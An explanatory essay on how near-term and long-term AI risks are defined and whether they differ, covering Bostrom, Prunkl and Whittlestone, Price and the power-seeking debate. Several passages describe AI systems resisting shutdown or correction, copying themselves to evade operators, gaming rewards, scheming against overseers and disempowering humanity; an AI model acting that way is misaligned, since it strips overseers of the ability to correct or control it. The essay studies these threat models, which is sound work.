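# Near-term and long-term AI risk: whether they differ, and what the division does to funding and attention

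## What do "near-term" and "long-term" AI risk mean?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them into two groups. Near-term risks come from systems that companies and governments already use or soon will, such as a program that ranks job applicants unfairly or a chatbot that writes convincing scams. Long-term risks come from systems far more capable than these, and the worst of these risks is human extinction. Researchers, funders and legislators all use the two labels. Critics of the long-term worry often call it a distraction from harm that is happening now.

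People often use "near-term" and "long-term" in ways that don't match the labels' literal meaning, which is about dates. Somebody who expects human-level AI in three years may still call its dangers "long-term", and job losses that unfold over decades can count as "near-term".

### The basic terms

Near-term risk mostly means present harms, which are the damage that AI systems already in use do to people, such as discrimination, fraud, misinformation or job loss. One much-discussed example is the risk score that American judges consult to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the scoring software wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones.

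Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control, causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. For example, a small group could start a pandemic with a pathogen that AI had helped them design. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat such misuse, together with accidents, as one of two main routes to the worst outcomes. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a program for designing medicines to design toxic molecules instead. It produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. In the other route, the AI system itself pursues goals that clash with human interests and resists correction.

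Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied the term to risks that "threaten the entire future of humanity". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, adopt the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which is based on the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a collapse from which society could never rebuild or a dystopia with no way out.

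Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Under permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps comfortably, but have no real influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a disaster, if institutions handed decisions to AI systems one at a time until nobody could reverse the arrangement. By the authors' test, a pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, as long as the survivors could restore a viable civilisation and kept a say in its direction.

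Not everyone uses these definitions. Swoboda and colleagues would restrict "existential" to extinction because most of the current discussion is about extinction. They also found writers on both sides using the terms interchangeably. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of the danger, appears to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and a critic of the focus on extinction, has conflated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". This looseness causes practical problems because different risks need different responses. Stockpiles of food and vaccines might keep a plague from ending civilisation, but would do nothing about a slow transfer of power to machines.

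Strong AI is an older name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, which most writers now call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In its original sense, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), strong AI was the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". To attack that claim, Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols, until people outside could not tell his answers from a native speaker's. He would still understand no Chinese. A machine could therefore outperform people at everything and not be strong AI in Searle's sense. Arguments about risk concern performance, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system needs neither consciousness nor hostility to be dangerous.

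A related term, transformative AI, refers to AI whose effects on society would be as large as those of the industrial revolution, regardless of how its abilities compare with a human's. Some large funders use the term to set the scope of their grants.

### Where the division came from

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, which more than 8,000 people signed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, gives examples of the research the letter called for and groups them under the headings "short-term" and "long-term".

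Under the short-term heading came unemployment and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Four engineering problems followed:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its specification;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly all the same;
- security against tampering;
- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

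The same four problems reappear under the long-term heading, this time for systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The two versions of the validity problem, for example, are closely related. In the short-term version, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. In the long-term version, a very capable system manipulates the reward signal meant to measure how well it is doing.

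Russell and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between short-term and long-term work. They defended the long-term work as a modest investment, like insuring a house that will probably never burn down. But they listed jobs, weapons and privacy only as short-term issues, and later lists of near-term issues kept much of that grouping.

A year later, after helping to organise four White House workshops on AI, Crawford and Calo complained that hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems without an agreed method for assessing their sustained effects on the people subject to them. Public debate, they said, focused on thought experiments about a machine that rules or destroys humanity, or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. They cited an algorithm that Chicago's police used to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that it made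 the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime. They also cited a program for predicting complications from pneumonia, which advised doctors to send asthma patients home. It did so because the hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records used to train the program. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to put much more money into studying cases like these.

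Two public statements in 2023 carried the argument well beyond the research world. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. The letter spans both sides of the division. Its four central questions concern propaganda and untruth, the automation of jobs, the replacement of humanity by nonhuman minds, and the loss of control over civilisation. Its first footnote cites both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Gebru has been among the best-known critics of the existential-risk debate.

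The second statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May, was a single sentence. It put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" and left out bias, jobs and propaganda. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement's brevity was meant to open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke of confronting immediate risks such as misinformation together with future threats, but he did so in the press release, not in the statement itself.

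By then each concern had a research community with its own name. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "AI ethics" for those who focus mainly on immediate impacts and "AI safety" for those concerned with existential threats, and notes that the names are a convenience. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that the two communities work in silos, and instead contrasts them by how they approach aligning AI with human purposes. Safety researchers treat it as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Their technical interests overlap more than this suggests, since ethics researchers ask for transparency, safety researchers ask for interpretability, and both want to understand how opaque systems work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents two uses of the word "safety": a long-standing one limited to preventing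 catastrophe, and a broader one that includes accidents and misuse of any size.

### Four dimensions under two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected other writers' definitions of the two terms and found that they relied on different criteria. Sometimes a single definition used one criterion for near-term and another for long-term. For example, the policy researcher Miles Brundage had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more strongly, once AI is far more advanced.

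Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four dimensions that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix together, all of them matters of degree. Capabilities ranges from today's systems to much more advanced ones, and impacts ranges from immediate effects on society to those much further in the future. Certainty ranges from well-understood problems to speculative ones, and extremity from effects of any size to particularly large-scale ones.

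Only capabilities and impacts concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity are better understood as motives. Some people choose a problem because the evidence for it is clear, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng did when he compared fear of advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Others choose one because the stakes are high. These motives conflict because the largest imaginable harms tend to have the least evidence, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be a major cause of the split between the communities. Moral views also affect the choice. Someone who believes that the worst-off should be helped first may work on discrimination regardless of the forecasts for AI.

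The two-way label hides all this, so people end up misunderstanding what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

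The label also leaves gaps. If "near-term" means both current technology and immediate effects, the slow consequences of current technology, such as changing expectations of privacy, have no obvious place. Prunkl and Whittlestone say most of their own research falls into this gap.

### Three risks on the four scales

Biased hiring software, an AI-assisted pandemic and mass unemployment make a useful trial, because they are all familiar and sit in quite different places.

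| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Current systems | Immediate, with possible effects on inequality for generations | Fairly high | Modest for each decision, large in total |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Current systems or somewhat better ones | Possibly within a few years | Low | Very high, perhaps existential |
| Mass unemployment | Anywhere from current systems to strong AI | Years to decades | Disputed | High, though not a threat to survival |

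Hiring software comes closest to fitting the "near-term" label. Crawford and Calo reported employers using AI to guide hiring as early as 2016. The bias they documented came from related uses, such as Google searches, where first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records checks. Even so, one entry in the table doesn't fit the label. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. If they could, a near-term system would have a long-term impact.

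A pandemic caused with the help of AI fits partly under each label. Its possible scale and its uncertainty place it with the long-term risks, and no such disaster has happened, but the technology largely exists already. The fullest recent evidence is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments on AI safety. It records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also cites a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguard. The risk remains uncertain because it is hard to assess how far the practical difficulty of obtaining such weapons still holds attackers back.

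Unemployment has been treated as both a near-term and a long-term risk. Russell and colleagues listed it as short-term. Eight years later, the pause letter raised the automation of all jobs alongside the loss of control of civilisation. The two versions differ in how much AI must be able to do, since taking over some writing jobs requires far less capability than leaving people with nothing to be paid for. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists disagreed about what would follow.

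Another problem with defining "long-term" by capability is that the reference point moves. The near-term systems Prunkl and Whittlestone had in mind in 2020 were narrow tools for tasks like medical diagnosis and predictive policing. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were describing general-purpose systems that passed professional licensing exams in law and medicine. A danger that depended on "much more advanced" AI in 2020 may now depend on a commercially available product, even though the harm itself has not changed.

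Bengio and colleagues, with Prunkl as one of two lead writers, sort risks by how the harm comes about, which the four scales don't cover. Their three categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The chapter on malicious use includes both scams and biological weapons, and the one on malfunctions includes both chatbots that invent legal precedents and loss of control. They use "systemic" for risks that follow from widespread use of AI across society, such as job loss. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the providers of those models must assess and reduce it.

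Sorting risks by mechanism did not determine which harms to include. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability. It keeps fraud and job loss but leaves four topics from the 2025 edition (bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage) to other assessments, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

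## What would make catastrophic risk from advanced AI different in kind?

Catastrophic risks from advanced AI would differ in kind from the harm AI does today if the methods that regulators, courts and engineers already use would fail against them. If the risks were only much larger, those methods could still work with more money and staff. Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Existential Risks* that every threat to humanity's survival, from asteroids to badly programmed machines, has features that "make ordinary risk management ineffective".

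Six arguments support that view, but only one is specific to AI. The other five apply just as well to an engineered plague or a nuclear war, and some also apply to present harms.

### Irreversibility

Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or everyone) and how severely. A harm is "endurable" if the victims can recover or at least cope, and "terminal" if it destroys them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is terminal and affects everyone.

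Irreversibility alone doesn't separate present harms from catastrophic ones. Many ordinary harms are terminal for the people who suffer them, and Bostrom's examples include death, severe brain injury, a life sentence and genocide. AI systems already in use can also do irreversible harm, for example when a defendant loses years in prison because a risk score was wrong.

Human extinction or permanent disempowerment would differ from smaller harms because nobody could respond afterwards, either because no one was alive or because the people alive were unable to act. After a wrongful imprisonment, by contrast, other people can free the defendant, pay compensation and withdraw the software. This is a difference in kind for humanity as a whole, but not for an individual victim, who dies whether the disaster is small or large. Bostrom took humanity's viewpoint, and called the world wars and the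 Black Death "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Readers can reject that attitude to past victims and still accept that a disaster without survivors is a special case.

It is also hard to know in advance which disasters would be terminal. Bostrom, for instance, left open whether any survivors of a nuclear war would later die out, and he counted such a war as an existential risk because nobody could be sure that it wasn't one.

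### No second attempt

People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes by going through many of them. Bostrom argued that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from the first error. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also concludes that these risks call for "foresight rather than trial and error". In an interview for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he added that trial and error only really works while people still feel the pain of what went wrong.

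Learning from a harm can limit the total damage it does, even if it keeps recurring. Suppose an AI system causes damage L, and after each occurrence people fix enough to halve the damage from the next one. The total is L + L/2 + L/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2L. Now suppose an event from which there is no recovery has a 1% chance of happening in any one year. The chance of getting through 30 years without it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.74. The event therefore has about a 26% chance of happening within 30 years and about a 63% chance within a century, and nobody could learn from it afterwards. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, also pointed out that a disaster that is improbable in any given year becomes more likely over a longer period.

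The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate, and the contrast depends on several other assumptions, including that people learn from the recoverable harm. If each repeat is 90% as bad as the last, the total rises to 10L, and if nobody learns anything, the total has no limit. Learning requires someone to notice the harm and have the power to stop it. A job applicant whom a program silently rejects may not know about the harm or be able to stop it.

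Another assumption is that the yearly chance stays at 1%. People can reduce a danger without first suffering the disaster. If they halved the yearly chance every ten years, the chance of a disaster within 30 years would fall to about 16%, and the total chance over any length of time would never exceed about 18%.

Irreversibility doesn't affect the 26%, either, since a flood with a 1% yearly chance is just as likely to happen within 30 years. It affects the size of the loss, because people can rebuild and raise the walls after a flood but can't recover from an irreversible event. A comparison therefore needs a figure, C, for the loss from the unrecoverable event. The expected loss over 30 years is 0.26C, which exceeds 2L once C is about eight times L. If the yearly chance were one in 100,000, C would have to be about 6,700 times L. The result therefore depends mostly on the probability and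 the size of the loss, which are what people disagree about.

People can also learn from near misses instead of errors, up to a point. Bostrom noted that small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the odds of a large one, though he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent. Ord describes a Soviet submarine, B-59, whose captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American warships during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, those two officers' agreement would have been enough to fire, but B-59 also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. People can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it, and this one became public only decades later.

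AI developers can study small failures as they occur. But the failures of weak systems may not be a good guide to those of strong ones, since a system that cannot escape oversight gives little evidence of what a more capable one would do.

### A hazard that resists correction

An AI system with goals at odds with its operators' might work against the people trying to contain it. An oil spill is hard to clean up, but it does not do this. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) point out the danger in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and call this kind of hazard "uniquely adversarial". The system could, for example, store copies of itself elsewhere in case somebody switched it off.

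Such a system would not have to hate anyone or fear death to be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine told to fetch the coffee. The machine cannot fetch anything if it is off, so even this modest goal gives it a reason to stay on. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing drugs on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure.

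By contrast, a present harm that Hendrycks and colleagues also describe came from a program that health providers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. The program treated past spending as a measure of illness. Because less money goes to black patients than to white patients with the same needs, it identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have. A 2019 study exposed the flaw. People may be slow to fix a program like this, or have reasons not to, but the program does nothing to stop them.

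An advanced AI would be a new kind of opponent if it were far more capable than everyone trying to restrain it. Police and armies already deal with opponents who hide, lie and fight back. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states keep the peace partly because each fears what the others could do to it. Such deterrence requires opponents of roughly comparable strength.

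If such systems came to exist, this would be a difference in kind, because people fixing a technology can normally assume it won't resist. But the argument applies only if machines seek power and are good at getting it, and philosophers disagree about how likely that is. It also doesn't cover a gradual handover of decisions to AI, which could happen without the machines resisting.

### Scale and future generations

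If we count only the lives of people alive today, larger disasters differ from smaller ones in degree, so one that kills eight billion people is eight times as bad as one that kills one billion. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* separates concern for these deaths from a second reason for concern, that extinction or permanent collapse would also prevent an enormous number of possible people from living happy lives.

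The second reason makes extinction much worse than a disaster that leaves even a few million survivors. Ord estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations, whose existence depends on ours not dying out. He came to the subject reluctantly after years of work on global poverty, doubting that it could be as urgent as present suffering. He ended up thinking that future people may be even less able to protect themselves than today's poor.

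How much this adds depends on ethical assumptions. Bostrom said that the multiplier depends on whether, and how much, one discounts future benefits. Economists often apply a yearly discount, which can make later generations hardly matter. At 3% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about 5% of the same benefit today, and one 500 years away counts for less than a millionth.

Some philosophers object to counting at all the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) cites work by Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that the world is no better for containing happy people who would otherwise never have existed. He also cites writers who suspect that our descendants might suffer, or that wiser and more numerous posthumans might replace us. Someone who holds one of these views can still want to prevent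 a catastrophe that would kill billions of living people, but would have less reason to treat extinction as a separate category.

### Weak incentives and neglect

A company that sells a discriminatory hiring tool may lose customers or a lawsuit. Liability law discourages harm by making whoever is responsible pay afterwards. After an extinction there would be no plaintiff and no court, and even a catastrophe that most people survived could cost more than any company owns, so the threat of damages does little to make developers careful about the worst outcomes. The law can also punish dangerous conduct even if nobody is hurt, as it does with reckless driving, but legislators usually write such rules for dangers they have already seen.

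Markets do too little to reduce existential risk. Bostrom described reducing it as a global public good, meaning that everybody benefits whether or not they helped pay. Each country or company is therefore tempted to leave the cost to others. In a lecture published on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh adds that people not yet born would gain the most but cannot pay or vote today.

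Competition makes matters worse. Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies to give AI systems more and more tasks to keep up with their rivals. In their fictional example, a hacker uses a company's model against a bank, and the company's risk officer asks for a delay. The executives reply that the attack failed and that last time turned out fine. They release a stronger model, which terrorists use to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

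Still, incentives to prevent near-term harms are also weak, so the difference is mostly one of degree. A social media company whose software promotes enraging posts to keep people watching does not pay for the damage to public debate, and victims of bias may not know that they have a claim. Extinction is different only in that it would leave no legal remedy at all.

The last argument is that these risks are neglected. In 2002 Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work existed on them, and suspected that people find it hard to fear a kind of disaster they have never witnessed. In a talk hosted by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Ord said that humanity spends more on ice cream than on protecting its long-term potential, according to NTI's account, *Risky Business*. Hendrycks and colleagues counted about fifty papers on making AI more capable for every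 one on safety.

Neglect is a fact about institutions at a particular date, not about the risk itself. By 2024 Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, and California's legislature had passed a bill aimed largely at catastrophic AI risk. Thorstad cites both as evidence of unprecedented concern. Neglect is a reason to think that the next dollar or researcher would achieve a lot, but that reason weakens as money and researchers arrive.

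### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that responding to this uncertainty by concentrating on harms that are certain gets risk management backwards. The slogan he proposes in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) means that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

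Other fields apply the same principle. Emergency departments accept many false alarms from people with chest pain because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. In both cases, the burden of proof falls on whoever risks making the worse error. Price likewise puts a heavy burden on anyone who wants to set catastrophic AI risk aside.

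His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Thiokol argued for hours that the cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the figure at about one in 100.

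For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a model, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. He calls that a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. The limit is generous, because a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths, compared with 0.07 for *Challenger* at the engineers' odds. He doesn't say whether it should apply to each year, each new model or the whole development of the technology, though the choice would matter a great deal.

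One objection is that nobody has good probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that decision-makers often have to use imprecise and contested estimates because doing nothing is also a choice.

A more serious objection is known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with a fortune tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can name a fortune large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. By the same reasoning, anybody who describes a terrible enough disaster could claim the entire safety budget, and speculative dangers would outweigh every documented harm.

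Price accepts that this is a reasonable point, but answers that people should look at the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". That answer works only if the estimates deserve some trust. The survey he cites for them appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that Ord helped to start and where worry about existential risk is common. There is also no agreed way to weigh a well-documented harm against a poorly documented one. *Democratising Risk*, a critical chapter about the study of existential risk, lists this among the field's unanswered questions.

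Price's slogan is more persuasive as a rule about what to investigate than about how much to spend. It also applies to bans, since banning an AI system that could have stopped a plague might itself be a catastrophic mistake, and a small chance of that deserves attention too. Price wants the same institutions to deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks, and regards the quarrel between the two camps as a distraction.

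### Would advanced AI seek power?

The strongest challenge to the case for distinctness concerns the argument about resistance. Thorstad, whose paper dates from June 2026, describes the power-seeking argument as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI. He works from a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set it out in 2021 as a series of claims about the period up to 2070:

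1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals of their own.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
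6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth claims rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, will help an agent succeed whatever it ultimately wants. Russell's coffee machine is the standard illustration.

Thorstad thinks this idea is too weak to show that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. Even if power helps with a wide range of goals, agents with those goals may not pursue it, let alone pursue it that far. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone defending the conclusion has to show that AI systems would lack any such restraint.

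A common reply is that developers can't specify goals precisely, so the restraint may be missing. There are small-scale examples of this. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They trained another to open chests with keys, and it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

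This is the least convincing part of his paper. Language models can recognise the correct answer to a question about ethics, but the worry is about what a system does while pursuing a goal. Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which recent models schemed against their overseers.

Thorstad has a stronger case on the mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known of several theorems about power-seeking. Their agent moves between a limited number of states, each with its own reward. A state gives the agent more power if the agent can do better from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. They proved that if one choice keeps more options open than another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour it as favour the narrower choice. For example, if an agent can end up in any of ten states with ten different rewards,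 and one of those states is permanent shutdown, then shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of the shuffles. In most shuffles, therefore, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

Thorstad first objects that the theorem doesn't establish the conjecture. An agent that prefers to stay on, or to be well placed to achieve its goals, might have a harmless goal such as saving the whales. He also shows that the result depends heavily on modelling shutdown as a single state. Suppose the designers replace that state with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. The same theorem then implies that most agents would head for Dreamland. If they would, there is an easy remedy for the danger. If a clever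 agent would instead stay away because it sees that the Dreamland states are all much alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

Thorstad's best objection is that agents don't get their values at random. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. His capacity for moral learning and his upbringing made the swap very unlikely. Training might make bad values similarly unlikely in an AI system, however many bad sets of values are possible in principle.

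*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a partial defence in response to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney imagines an agent that has random goals and always chooses whatever best serves them. He defines power as the range of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. He proves that, under several precise versions of this definition, such an agent is more likely to choose a position with more power than one with less.

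He also proves that no definition of power can predict the choice in every case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that likes every outcome except one takes the first option, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome takes the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Neither option is simply more powerful, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

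The prediction that agents will seek power is much firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost every goal. Tarsney expects most agents to be tempted by such power unless they already have very good prospects or the attempt would require them to give up a great deal. Instrumental convergence predicts relatively little in a world of many rivals where nobody can hope to dominate and trying is dangerous. The argument's strength therefore depends on how far ahead of everyone else a single AI system could get.

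Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Their values could leave them uninterested in power or lead them to use it well. He and Thorstad agree on this. The open question is how reliably training shapes a system's goals, and a theorem about random goals cannot answer it.

Cappelen and colleagues make a more modest defence. They accept a critic's general point that states seek power without wiping each other out, but say the argument need only lower the chance that AI turns out safe by a few percentage points to matter to their estimate. They add that circumstances matter as well as goals. A mild interest in self-preservation becomes more dangerous if people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their aims.

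If Thorstad is right, AI lacks the feature that would set it apart from other threats to survival. It could still be dangerous. A group could use AI to make a plague and do irreversible harm even if the AI system had no goals of its own, and people could give up control voluntarily. But the reason to treat these dangers differently from present harms would then be the same as the reason to treat a nuclear war differently from a car accident.

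Thorstad and Price also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks the attention governments now give to existential risk calls for a correspondingly strong argument, while Price demands near-certainty from those who dismiss the risk. The disagreement is smaller if the burden depends on how much a precaution would sacrifice. A small probability of catastrophe is enough to justify testing a new model for dangerous behaviour, because testing takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent. Stopping AI development would need much better evidence, because it would mean giving up large benefits, including some that save lives.

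## Are the two kinds of risk continuous with each other?

Human extinction and an unfair loan decision could be different kinds of outcome and still share some causes. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake. In their view, the research and rules we develop for today's systems also affect how well we will cope with more powerful ones.

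Near-term and long-term risks might be continuous in three ways. Present harms might build up into a catastrophe. The same technical faults might cause both small failures and very large ones. Or highly capable AI might arrive so soon that "long-term" is the wrong word for its dangers.

### Can present harms build up into a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, that build up until they pass a critical threshold.

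Kasirzadeh treats the decisive picture as the conventional one and quotes Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". The accumulative picture is compatible with this, because a society that has been weakening for decades may still pass a moment after which it can't recover, even if nobody notices at the time. Kasirzadeh is concerned with what leads up to that moment, which could include the harms that AI ethics researchers already study.

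Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the harms of existing AI may "magnify, complicate, or exacerbate" other existential risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, even if nobody ever builds strong AI. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without causing one on its own, much as high blood pressure raises the chance of a stroke. The paper focuses on how AI affects the information people rely on and the balance of power between states, companies and citizens.

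Here is one pathway of this kind, from false information to a pandemic that civilisation does not survive:

1. Social media software promotes whatever keeps people watching, and generative AI makes convincing falsehoods cheap to produce.
2. People stop agreeing on basic facts and stop trusting health agencies, courts and the press.
3. Governments can no longer persuade their citizens to accept emergency measures, or each other to share data and vaccines.
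4. A severe pandemic begins and spreads much further than it would have done otherwise.
5. Food and power supplies fail, states fight over what is left, and the survivors never rebuild.

The early steps have partly happened, and many countries went through a mild version of the middle ones during COVID-19. No pandemic has led to the last step, permanent collapse, for humanity as a whole. Suppose that the loss of trust, the failed response and the severe pandemic each had a 50% chance of following from the step before, and that permanent collapse then had a one-in-1,000 chance. The chance of the whole chain would be about one in 8,000. AI would account for only part of that risk, since pandemics and mistrust also exist without it.

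The pathway also becomes implausible if people repair the damage fast enough. Suppose damage to a society's institutions is scored in points, with collapse at 50. If AI adds 3 points a year and people repair a tenth of the existing damage each year, the score levels off at 30, where yearly repairs also equal 3 points, and the collapse never happens. If people repair only a twentieth each year, the score climbs towards 60 and passes 50 in the thirty-fifth year.

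These numbers are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. For small harms to add up to a catastrophe, they have to keep growing or weaken the institutions that repair the damage. False information might weaken those institutions, because voters and judges need accurate information to correct anything. A sceptic can answer that cheap printing and television also spread lies, and that societies adapted to both. AI might also help repair damage, for example by speeding up vaccine design.

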